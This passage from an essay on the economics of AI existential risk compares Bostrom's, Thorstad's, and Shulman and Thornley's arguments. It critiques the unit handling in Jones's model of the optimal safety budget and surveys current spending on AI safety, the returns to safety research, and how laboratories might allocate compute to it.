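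Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) is the best-known version of that argument. It estimates that if humanity could one day settle the surrounding galaxies, every second of delay loses room for about 10^14 lives, even counting only biological ones. Bostrom still put reducing existential risk ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people can influence lasts years or decades. If the future is a billion years long, a delay of ten million years loses 1 percent of it, the same expected loss as a 1 percent risk of extinction. Bostrom therefore concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

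The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), challenges the assumption that a humanity that survives this century would go on to enjoy such a future. Suppose that every century is worth v and carries the same probability r of extinction. The value of the future is then

v × (1 − r)/r.

At a risk of r = 20 percent per century, the expected value of the future is 4v, where v is the value of one century. Removing all of this century's risk raises it to 5v, and the gain is one v whatever the value of r. People who believe that humanity faces high risks century after century can't also claim that surviving this one is worth trillions of lives.

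Thorstad's opponents can answer that the danger is temporary and will drop sharply if humanity gets through a "time of perils". The drop must be steep and lasting, since a risk of even 1 percent a century limits humanity's expected future to about 10,000 years. Superintelligence might cause such a drop. Bostrom argues that a well-behaved superintelligence could help prevent wars and counter engineered diseases. In that case, surviving the arrival of AI would be worth far more than one century, but so would having the AI, since it would reduce these other risks.

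To compare these views, we can ask how long a delay would be justified if it cut the launch risk by one percentage point. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year. If only people alive today count, and a successful launch would transform their lives, cutting the risk by one point therefore justifies a delay of about 16 months.

| Whose lives count | Delay worth accepting to cut risk by one percentage point |
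|---|---|
| People alive today | About 16 months |
| Everyone, if extinction risk stays at 20% a century | About 4.5 years |
| Everyone, over a billion safe years | 10 million years |

The first two rows are surprisingly close. Counting future people greatly changes the value of delay only if they are likely to exist.

### Large safety budgets without future generations

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments can justify spending on safety without a view about the next billion years, using the ordinary cost-benefit analysis that the US government already applies to road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to calculate a 17 percent risk of such an event over the next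 century, or 1.85 percent per decade. That gives the average American about a 1 percent chance of dying in a global catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They then cost a ten-year programme of measures such as vaccine prototypes, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. The total is less than $400 billion, and they assume that it would cut the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The value of the programme follows in three steps:

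1. A cut of 0.1 points in the risk of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points, since at least five in nine people would die.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million per life, the lowest value that the Department of Transportation uses.
3. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and the discount rate is 7 percent, it is worth $646 billion today.

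About 80 percent of that, or $517 billion, would go to Americans alive today, so the programme pays for itself even if only their benefits are counted. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that cut, the department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds like this one and judging that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them, which is an intuition rather than a measurement. But they budget at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance, and on their most cautious assumptions, that spending would pay for itself if it cut the decade's risk by about 1 in 65,000.

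Shulman and Thornley also think that governments should not act on the longtermist argument that the loss of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, because it would justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today, such as cutting pensions and medical care to build underground colonies, for a tiny reduction in risk. Voters would not put up with that. They claim that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist one. They see a smaller role for longtermism in persuading people to pay for things like refuges that mainly benefit later generations.

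The interests of people alive today thus support both a large safety budget and, in Bostrom's model, an early launch. The two conclusions are compatible because safety research costs money, while delaying the launch means that some people die waiting. Shulman and Thornley's calculation therefore can't be used to decide how long to wait, since it includes no benefits from AI and so no loss from delay.

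### The dispute over Bostrom's paper

Bostrom's earlier writing helped to found longtermism, and many readers were dismayed that his new paper counts only people alive today. Häggström calls its reasoning reckless and accuses Bostrom of giving himself an alibi, because he can answer any objection to the conclusions by saying that they are only what the person-affecting view implies. Häggström rejects this excuse because Bostrom chose which view to analyse first, and the analysis of the other may come too late.

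Jan Kulveit raised a different objection on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. He argued that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* misdescribes even the people it counts, because people alive today want more than healthy years for themselves. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. It could be one part of a "moral parliament", in which a person who is unsure about ethics gives several theories some influence, and he thinks it useful to work out what each theory implies. He conceded that the wish for the world not to end needs a separate analysis, which he had put off.

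Another critic on the forum said that the assumptions decide the answer, since humanity should obviously gamble if only existing people matter and only AI can save them from death. By the same reasoning, the critic argued, every earlier generation should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality. The critic also complained that Bostrom states key conclusions without conditions, including the comparison of superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. Bostrom pointed to the words "existing people" in the title, and the paper also says that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". But the complaint is fair, because the abstract and conclusion repeat the surgery comparison without the qualification.

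The surgery comparison also leaves out the question of who decides, since a heart patient can refuse an operation but nobody can opt out of a launch. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. He would not require everyone's consent, because that would amount to a ban. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent, but he replied on the forum that analyzing the trade-offs can inform the choice no matter who ought to make it, and that the real decision will probably come from a far from ideal process anyway.

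Bostrom also notes in the paper that P can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. One critic objected that, on this reading, the launch-or-never test makes it acceptable to kill 97 percent of people at random if the other 3 percent live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous, yet it at least leaves survivors, while a 97 percent chance of extinction would probably leave none. Bostrom answered that the test shows only when life expectancy rises, not what is acceptable, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. His answer is reasonable, but with it he concedes that life expectancy alone can't settle whether to launch.

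Supporters defended the paper by arguing that most people are closer to the person-affecting view than its critics admit. One pointed to falling birth rates, the slow response to climate change and a survey in which people did not regard human extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the plainest terms. Bostrom added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on nuclear waste or the climate. His critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any, and that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if they all lived happily until they died.

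The disagreement matters because a modest concern for future people is enough to change the answer. Suppose that each person alive today gives full weight to 20 future lives of 70 years, and that superintelligence would not affect those lives unless it caused extinction. That adds 1,400 years to both sides of Bostrom's comparison, and the cutoff becomes

P < 1 − (40 + 1,400)/(1,400 + 1,400) = 49 percent.

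With 200 future lives per person, about 1.6 trillion people in all, it falls to 9 percent. It would stay higher if superintelligence also made those later lives longer or better in a way that ordinary progress never would.

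## How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones's 2025 paper adds the safety spending that his growth model leaves out. In most of the cases he tries, he finds that a society should spend at least 1 percent of GDP a year for a decade, and in his central case almost 16 percent. His rule for choosing a budget is sound, but the largest figures come from treating ten years of spending as though it cost only as much as one year of spending.

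### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, which killed 1.3 million people in the United States and had a mortality rate he puts at about 0.3 percent. Americans stayed home to avoid the virus, and the country lost nearly 4 percent of GDP. If avoiding a 0.3 percent risk of death was worth that much, he reasons, avoiding a risk from AI that many experts put higher should be worth at least as much.

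The comparison shows that societies make large sacrifices for safety, but it doesn't establish how much to spend. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4 percent to be the right amount. A loss of 4 percent of GDP is about $3,400 per person at today's incomes. If it prevented as many deaths as occurred, 0.3 percent of the population, each life saved cost roughly $1.1 million, far below the official value of $10 million. People may well have been willing to pay more. In 2020, Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow estimated that Americans would give up 28 percent of GDP to avoid a pandemic with a mortality rate of 0.44 percent.

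### The rule for the best budget

Suppose that a person with income y spends x on safety and consumes the rest, c = y − x. At the end of the period, extinction strikes with probability P(x), which falls as x rises. Let V be the utility of the rest of the person's life and β the discount factor for the wait. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − P(x)) × β × V.

At the best budget, the last dollar's cost and benefit balance:

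u′(c) = −P′(x) × β × V.

Multiplying both sides by x, dividing by u′(c) × c and writing s for x/y turns this into

s/(1 − s) = risk elasticity × P × value of remaining life.

The risk elasticity is the percentage fall in P from one percent more safety spending. The last term is βV/(u′(c)c), the discounted value of the life still to come, measured in years of consumption. A life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 a year. With a risk of 1 percent and an elasticity of 0.01, the right-hand side is

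0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%,

and s is almost the same.

The 180 rests on decades of research and the 1 percent is a cautious reading of expert opinion, but the 0.01 elasticity is a guess. At that value, doubling the safety budget would lower a 1 percent risk only to 0.993 percent. In slides for a July 2025 meeting, Jones reached the same 1.8 percent with ten times the elasticity and one-tenth the risk. At the same meeting, Danial Lashkari (2025) questioned the 0.01 in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. Jones also softened his claim about spending at least 1.8 percent, from "likely optimal" in the January draft to "could be optimal" by March.

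### From the rule to 15.8 percent

The elasticity changes with the size of the budget, so an exact answer requires a formula for how spending lowers the risk. Jones splits the risk into a part that no amount of money can remove and a part that shrinks exponentially as spending rises:

P(s) = (1 − φ) × P₀ + φ × P₀ × e^(−ks), where k = −T × ln(1 − ξ).

| Symbol | Meaning | Central value | Range in the simulations |
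|---|---|---|---|
| P₀ | Risk of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| φ | Share of that risk that money could remove | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| ξ | Share of the removable risk that one whole year's GDP would eliminate | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
| T | Years until the danger strikes | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| – | Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |

At the central values, k is 6.93. Spending 10 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which adds up to one year's GDP, halves the removable risk, so total risk falls from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. Jones sets the curvature γ at 2, discounts by 1 percent a year and places no value on future generations.

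Two adjustments reduce the value of life from 180 years of consumption to 122. A 40-year-old with 40 years left will have only 30 left when the danger strikes, which brings it down to 135, and ten years of discounting does the rest. Putting everything into the balance condition leaves one equation:

e^(6.93s) = 4.23 × (1 − s)².

When s is zero, the left side is 1 and the right side is 4.23, so the first dollar buys protection worth $4.23. As spending rises, each additional dollar reduces the risk by less because less removable risk is left, and giving up that dollar is a greater loss because people are consuming less. The two sides are equal at s = 15.8 percent. Society would spend that share of GDP every year for ten years and lower the risk of extinction from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

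| Change from the central case | Best budget, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Money could remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| Money could remove four fifths of it | 20.8 | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of it | 12.5 | 0.57% |
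| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62% |
| Danger strikes in 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| Danger strikes in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

The optimal safety budget is largest when research is moderately effective. If spending a year's GDP eliminated only 20 percent of the removable risk, each dollar would buy too little safety to justify a large sacrifice. Society could also spend less if the same amount eliminated 80 percent, because a smaller budget would be enough to remove most of the risk that research can remove.

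The last row adds a future generation as numerous as the people alive today, and Jones values each newborn's life at twice that of a 40-year-old. Including this small amount of altruism nearly doubles the budget.

The curvature of utility (γ) has little effect on the best safety budget, though it determines almost all of the growth model's results. The best budget would be 18 percent with γ = 1 and about 14 percent with γ = 3. Curvature matters little here because people receive the income gains from AI whatever they spend on safety, and because Jones sets the value of life from data. Economists who disagree about utility at a hundred times today's income could therefore still agree on a safety budget.

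They would first have to agree on how effectively spending reduces the risk. The rough rule and the full model both assume a 1 percent risk and value a life at $10 million, but the rough rule gives 1.8 percent and the full model gives 15.8 percent. Lashkari's dollar comparison was about $1,000 a person under the rough rule and nearly $14,000 (16 percent of $86,000) under the full model. Nearly all of the gap comes from the elasticity, which is 0.275 at the full model's optimum, about 27 times its value in the rough rule.

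### When to spend nothing, and the simulations

The elasticity version of the rule can't tell a society whether to start spending. One percent more than nothing is still nothing, so with Jones's risk formula the elasticity at a budget of zero is always zero. The test is whether the first dollar pays for itself. It doesn't, and the best budget is zero, if

k × φ × P₀ × βV < 1.

In the central case, the left side is 4.23, from the equation above. Jones uses a simpler approximation that gives 3. With either figure, the best budget falls to zero if money can remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, or if the initial risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent. Spending nothing can therefore be the best choice even for people who value human life, if the risk is small enough or the research achieves little.

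Since nobody knows the right values, Jones drew them at random 10 million times from the ranges in the first table and solved for the best budget each time. He treated every value within a range as equally likely.

| Simulation | Mean budget, % of GDP a year | Runs with at least 1% | Runs with zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 8.1 | 65.1% | 33.1% |
| One future generation counts | 18.4 | 84.2% | 15.0% |
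| Initial risk of 0 to 10% | 20.7 | 86.5% | 12.8% |

Very few runs fall between zero and 1 percent. Once the first dollar is worth spending, a large budget usually is too.

The mean budgets depend largely on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Raising the top of the range for risk from 2 to 10 percent raises the mean budget from 8.1 to 20.7 percent of GDP. The main version uses the 2 percent limit, although the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the risk at 5 percent or more. Under the range for effectiveness, spending a year's GDP is as likely to eliminate 5 percent of the removable risk as 95 percent, which reflects a lack of evidence.

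The mean of 8.1 percent is an average across Jones's simulations, each of which finds the best budget for someone who knows the true values. A real government must pick one budget without knowing them. With the same ranges and equations, the best budget for that government is between 10 and 11 percent of GDP. This is only modestly higher than the mean, but it shows that the mean shouldn't be read as a recommendation.

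These results hardly changed as the paper moved towards publication. The January 2025 draft already included the 15.8 and 8.3 percent figures. The abstract of the book chapter, Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), repeats the Covid figures and the conclusion about 1 percent of GDP, but extends the horizon from "the next decade" to "the next decade or two". Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports the same simulations and puts 1 percent of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year. Jones told Gilson that he couldn't name the exact number, but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

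### Ten years of spending at the price of one

A simple calculation shows that 15.8 percent is too high. Removing half of a 1 percent risk is worth 0.005 × 122, or about 60 percent of one year's income, a figure that appears in Jones's paper. Spending 15.8 percent of income for ten years removes only two thirds of that half, which is worth about 40 percent of a year's income. The spending adds up to 158 percent of a year's income, about four times what the protection is worth to the people paying for it.

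The error lies in the units. In the risk formula, people pay s in each of ten years, and the protection builds up over the whole decade. In the balance condition, Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption but the cost in decades, so ten years of sacrifice count as one. If a life is worth 180 years of consumption, it is worth 18 decades of it. With that correction the equation becomes

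e^(6.93s) = 0.423 × (1 − s)².

The first dollar now buys 42 cents' worth of protection, so the best budget in the central case is zero. The best budget is also zero in nearly every other row of the sensitivity table, though counting one future generation still justifies spending about 5 percent of GDP. A rough calculation suggests that the best budget would also be zero in about five in six of the main simulation's runs.

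The initial risk and the value of life enter the equation only as a product, so the correction has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. Jones's budgets for a ten-year horizon are therefore right for risks ten times as high as those he states.

| Initial risk | Best budget as published or by the same equation | Best budget with all ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
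| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |
| 16.2% | 44.2% | 21.0% |

The corrected model recommends spending nothing if the initial risk is below about 2.4 percent. At the survey's median risk of 5 percent, it still recommends spending 8.3 percent of GDP a year, and at the mean of 16.2 percent, more than a fifth of GDP. The model therefore supports heavy spending on AI safety if we take the surveys at face value, but it doesn't support Jones's striking claim that a 1 percent risk is enough to justify it.

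The correction also makes uncertainty matter more. Lashkari raises the possibility of ambiguity aversion, in which a planner who can't settle on one probability prepares for the worst in the plausible range. With full costs, such a planner would spend nothing if the highest plausible probability were 2 percent, and 15.8 percent of GDP if it were 10 percent. How seriously the planner takes the highest estimates then matters more than the average.

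The rough rule needs the same correction, because its 1.8 percent is a share of a single year's GDP. Spread over ten years, that is 0.18 percent a year, or about $56 billion for the United States. The spending it implies doesn't fall to zero, because a constant elasticity makes the first dollars extremely productive, whereas on Jones's exponential curve they are barely more productive than the dollars that follow.

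The data give no reason to prefer either shape. Jones sets his curve by assuming how far a whole year's GDP, some $31 trillion, would reduce the risk, and then uses the curve to estimate the effect of the first few billion. His closing proposal is far smaller. In slides from August 2025, he called spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, about $100 billion a year, "straightforward to justify". Over ten years that comes to $1 trillion. If the lives of 340 million Americans are valued at $10 million each, the programme would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by 0.03 percentage points, from 1 percent to 0.97 percent. The central curve predicts a little over a third of that reduction, so early safety spending would have to be nearly three times as productive as Jones assumes for the programme to break even. That is quite possible, since the first projects in a neglected field are usually more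 productive than the average project in a $31 trillion programme would be.

More money could also do harm, which the exponential formula rules out because it assumes that spending can only lower P. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on the post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) feared that spending $100 billion a year might leave the world worse off than spending nothing. The commenter observed that people who work on AI risk already accuse one another of increasing it. Another commenter pointed out that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, roughly 1/2,000 of the $10 million per life in Jones's calculation. That is a good argument for a donor who wants to save as many lives as possible, but a weaker one for a government estimating how much its citizens would pay for their own safety, which is what the $10 million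 measures.

### Whether people value survival at $10 million each

As in the growth model, Jones counts extinction as the sum of many separate deaths. In *Existential AI risk*, a comment written for the same book, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) asked whether governments behave as if they agreed. She looked at asteroids, which also threaten many countries at once and could kill everyone.

Chevalier put the yearly chance that an asteroid destroys the United States, or a substantial part of it, at 2.4 in a million. She guessed that NASA's planetary defence programme, which changed the path of a harmless asteroid in 2022, had halved that risk. If so, the programme cuts the risk over ten years by 12 in a million, which saves about 4,100 lives on average in a population of 340 million. If it cost $3 billion, a generous estimate, the country paid about $0.75 million per life saved, a tenth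 of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for people ten years older.

If $0.75 million were the right value, even Jones's published equation would give a budget of zero at a 1 percent risk. If the equation counted all ten years of cost, the risk would have to exceed 24 percent for the first dollar to be worth spending.

But Congress may have been willing to pay more than it did for the same safety. Chevalier assumes constant returns, so that another $3 billion would have bought as much safety as the first. If it would have bought much less, Congress might have been right to stop there even if it valued a life at $10 million. She acknowledges that diminishing returns would raise the implied value of a life, though she still thinks spending is probably low by the usual standard. In a 2023 poll she cites, 60 percent of Americans wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's top priority and only 9 percent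 opposed it, so the public doesn't seem indifferent to extinction.

Chevalier offers two other explanations. People find it hard to judge whether a government is doing enough about a tiny probability, and with AI they can't even agree on what the probability is. Countries also have an incentive to let others pay. A country can vaccinate its own citizens first, but deflecting an asteroid protects everybody, and the United States and Europe pay for nearly all asteroid defence. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and minister Andrew Leigh, uses Jones's figures and similarly argues that the country that lowers the risk bears the whole cost, while the benefits go to every country and to people not yet born. Neither explanation changes the $10 million figure, but both make it unlikely that governments will spend anything close to what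 it implies.

Lashkari's comparison with climate change also points to much smaller budgets. He estimates the share that the United States spends on preventing climate change at 0.6 to 1.2 percent, even though it has clearer trends and more concrete harms than AI risk. He also asks whether the death of humanity is the same as the death of every individual. The pandemic and the asteroid programme can't settle this, because they show only what people paid, not what they would have refused to pay.

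### When the best protection is to slow down

In Jones's spending model, paying for safety never delays AI. The economist Joshua Gans thought that this missed the main difficulty. In *I think we will be ok*, he argued that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow the improvement of AI dramatically, and that nobody will do that because AI is too valuable.

Lashkari argued more cautiously that most proposals for reducing catastrophic risk would also affect how fast companies develop AI, which makes it hard to separate the choice of a safety budget from the choice of how much AI to build. He put all American investment in AI at about 1 percent of GDP. A safety budget of 1 percent of GDP would have matched that investment, and one of 15.8 percent would have been about 16 times as large. Research alone probably could not have absorbed so much.

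If society reduces the risk by delaying AI, how much it gives up depends on how fast AI would raise incomes, how much it would lengthen lives and how sharply utility levels off as incomes rise. Jones's spending model holds all three fixed.

Taking AI as given also removes the option of refusing it, which Growiec and Prettner allow. With γ = 2 and a launch risk of 0.003 percent, their planner refuses AI at every growth rate they try if there is also any chance that it will prove uncorrectable and cause extinction 50 years later. That result depends on their very high value of life, but the option also matters under milder assumptions. In Jones's own growth model with γ = 2, an AI that only raises growth is worth accepting if its risk is below 4.9 percent. Someone who accepts the survey's median risk of 5 percent would therefore want to stop such an AI if the risk stayed at 5 percent. Under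 the corrected spending model, the same person would spend 8.3 percent of GDP a year to make AI safer. On the central curve, that spending lowers the risk to about 3.9 percent, which is below the cutoff, so it could make the AI worth accepting.

Jones's August slides list possible strategies besides research grants, including slowing down and concentrating on narrow AI, for example in medical research. He also suggests paying for safety research with a tax on the chips used to train AI systems. The tax would probably also delay the danger by making training more expensive. His model can put a value on the safety research but not on the delay.

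## What is known about the returns to safety research

Safety budgets in models like Jones's depend on how much risk an extra dollar, researcher or chip removes. Nobody has measured this, but it is easy to work out how large the effect would have to be. If 335 million Americans each value their life at $10 million, their lives are worth $3.35 quadrillion in total. Spending $1 billion is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the probability of extinction by

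$1 billion / $3.35 quadrillion = 3 in 10 million.

This calculation gives the risk reduction needed to justify $1 billion of spending, which would be the same even if the research were useless. The threshold sounds low enough for almost any serious project to meet, but no experiment could distinguish a project that lowers the risk by 3 in 10 million from one that raises it by as much. A project that meets the threshold may still be a poor choice if another would remove ten times as much risk for the same money.

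Estimates of how much safety research reduces risk rest on judgement. Shulman and Thornley assumed a risk reduction for their whole programme against catastrophes, without estimating how much the AI part would contribute. Comparing grants with publications doesn't help much either. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, gets about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. This may be because AI companies fund a lot of interpretability research themselves. Grant records leave out that spending, so they can't be used to measure the return per dollar.

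### What the world spends now

The most detailed count of charitable money is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which covers 13 funders.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Plan for all catastrophic risks, not only AI |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250 million | Manifund's estimate; no published list of grants |
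| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Target from hiring material since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million | Its own plan for the year |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Grants from its main funding round |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million | Mixed |

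The rows add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, with some double counting where one funder gives through another. The 2026 total is probably too high. Manifund names about $530 million of Coefficient's grants so far this year, and replacing the $1 billion plan with that figure lowers the total to about $1.4 billion. Either way, charitable giving has at least doubled in a year. The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* put global spending in 2024 at just over $100 million, without giving a source, and concluded that it was thousands of times too low. Measured against 1 percent of American GDP, charitable giving is now about 200 times too low.

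Government spending is harder to add up. *A genealogy of AI safety* puts it ahead of philanthropy from around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia and others set up national programmes, but philanthropy has since grown so quickly that it may be ahead again. Some funds also combine government and private money. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million, includes contributions from charities, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Investors have put about another $268 million into safety start-ups, from which they expect a return.

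Companies may spend as much as the charities do, mostly on compute. Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6 percent of its AI research compute in the single week of July 13 to 20 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). The company spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, and paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of the year, according to its stock-market filing (cited in Gan, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, 2026). If all the rest went to research, 6 percent of it would be about $240 million a quarter, or nearly $1 billion a year. The true figure is probably lower, because the rest includes free users and internal use. The 6 percent also relies on staff labelling their own work as best they could.

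That share is well below what some have promised or proposed. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to controlling superintelligence, and a group of scientists led by Yoshua Bengio later called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Such shares are at best a rough guide to effort. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, which measures safety's share of companies' research, warns that the measure may have little to do with what matters.

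Few people work on AI safety. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 1,100 people worked on it full-time that year, up from 400 in 2022, and that 600 of the 1,100 did technical research.

### How quickly returns diminish

What the next dollar achieves at today's level depends on how fast returns fall as spending rises. Modellers usually choose one of three shapes.

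With logarithmic returns, every doubling of the budget removes the same amount of risk. If x is the budget and a is a constant, the next dollar lowers P by a/x, so it achieves less as the budget grows. If each doubling lowered P by only 1 in 10,000, raising the budget from $2 billion to $3 billion would lower it by about 6 in 100,000, or 200 times the break-even amount. Spending would remain worthwhile up to about $480 billion.

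Jones's spending model assumes exponential returns, meaning each dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining removable risk. On his central assumptions, the thousandth billion dollars reduces risk 98 percent as much as the first. The next billion would lower P by about 1.1 in 10 million, whether the world already spent $2 billion or $20 billion. That is too little to break even, so on these assumptions the best budget is zero once the model includes the full cost. Jones's published budget of 15.8 percent of GDP a year results from counting ten years of spending as one.

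If there is a threshold, research achieves nothing until it completely solves some problem. Suppose the solution cost $100 billion and the world would never spend more than $20 billion. The next dollar would then be wasted. It would be extremely valuable if total spending were already close to $100 billion.

| Shape of returns | Effect of the next dollar at $20 billion, relative to its effect at $2 billion |
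|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 10% |
| Square root | 32% |
| Exponential, on Jones's central assumptions | Nearly 100% |
| Known threshold at $100 billion | None at either level |

The square root in the table is the shape that Gan uses for the part of safety research that needs compute.

Nobody knows how much spending it would take to reach a threshold, so expected returns rise gradually instead of jumping at one point. Suppose that a solution could cost anywhere from $1 billion to $1 trillion, and that each of the ten doublings of spending in that range is equally likely to be the one that reaches the required amount. Each doubling then adds ten percentage points to the chance of success, which makes returns logarithmic. The philosopher Owen Cotton-Barratt has used this argument to defend logarithmic returns for problems of unknown difficulty. It is the best reason to think that the next dollar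 does more good now than it would in a much larger field, but it can't be used to estimate how much risk a solution would remove.

### When to spend a fixed budget

A funder with a fixed sum must also decide when to spend it. Toby Ord's *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014) gives reasons for both early and late work. Researchers working long before a danger arrives can't yet see what the dangerous systems will look like, which favours later work. Setting the direction of a field, training people and attracting newcomers are more valuable when done early, because their effects build up. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so a hundred people in the last year can't replace ten people over ten years. Ord recommended building up the field first and leaving most research on specific risks for later.

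*Allocating Risk Mitigation Across Time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives more weight to dangers that might come early. Work done now helps whenever AI arrives, while work planned for the 2040s is useless if AI arrives in 2030. Later scenarios will also attract more money and people before the danger comes. For example, suppose AI has a 20 percent chance of arriving soon, after the world has spent $1 billion on safety, and an 80 percent chance of arriving much later, after it has spent $50 billion. With logarithmic returns, the value of the next dollar is proportional to the scenario's probability divided by the amount spent, which is 0.2/1 for the early scenario and 0.8/50 for the late one. The dollar is therefore worth 12.5 times as much in the early scenario, even though that scenario is a quarter as likely.

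Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer modelled these considerations in *The Optimal Timing of Spending on AGI Safety Work* (2022) to find how fast funders should spend. In their model, funders hold capital that earns a return, and they can spend it on research or on influence over the people who build AI. Both lose value over time. The chance that advanced AI turns out well depends on how much research and influence the funders have built up when it arrives, and the arrival date is uncertain. Cook and Corlouer used a computer to search for the spending schedule with the best chance of success. They tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5 percent of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35 percent. The actual rate at the time was at most 3 percent. Earlier arrival dates favour faster spending, and many people now expect advanced AI sooner than they did in 2022.

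Much of the money has yet to reach the field. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the next wave of safety funding depended on two stock-market listings, and Anthropic has since completed one. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5 percent of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders plan to give away 80 percent of theirs, though not necessarily to AI safety.

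Funders who hold AI shares risk losing money if they wait to spend it. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter relayed an estimate of 10 percent from the AI system Claude and would have guessed higher. Another suggested that a crash might matter less than it seems, because safety money would be less valuable if AI had stalled. That is a reasonable argument for holding some AI shares, since they pay most when progress is fast and the danger is probably greatest. The argument fails if prices collapse for some other reason while AI research continues.

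### Whose compute should go to safety

To do more safety research, a laboratory must take chips away from customers or from capability research, the work of making AI more powerful. Gan calculates which of the two it should take them from. The model covers 18 months in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. The laboratory starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety and 45 percent serving customers, and the risk of catastrophe over the period is 75 percent.

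Gan sets the productivity of safety research to match a guess, based on the AI Futures Project's example, that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. At that productivity, ordinary safety work halves the hazard about every eight months. A regulator then chooses the split of compute that minimises the risk while ensuring that customers lose no more than 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise have received during the 18 months.

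If customers give up all the extra chips, a constant safety share of 14.8 percent uses all of that allowance and lowers the risk to 57.7 percent. On average, each 1 percent increase in safety compute lowers the risk by about 0.24 percent, which is 24 times the elasticity in Jones's rough rule. Both figures come from judgement, and the gap between them shows how little evidence the two modellers had.

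Taking chips from capability research instead delays each advance in AI, so safety researchers have longer to prepare for it. The world also spends longer exposed to each level of danger, but in Gan's main case the benefit of extra preparation is larger. But customers must wait longer for the finished system and for the chips that laboratories will no longer need for research.

| Source of one more percentage point of safety compute | Hazard removed | Services lost (index) | Hazard removed per unit of services lost |
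|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if all its chips can serve customers afterwards | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if none of them can | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |
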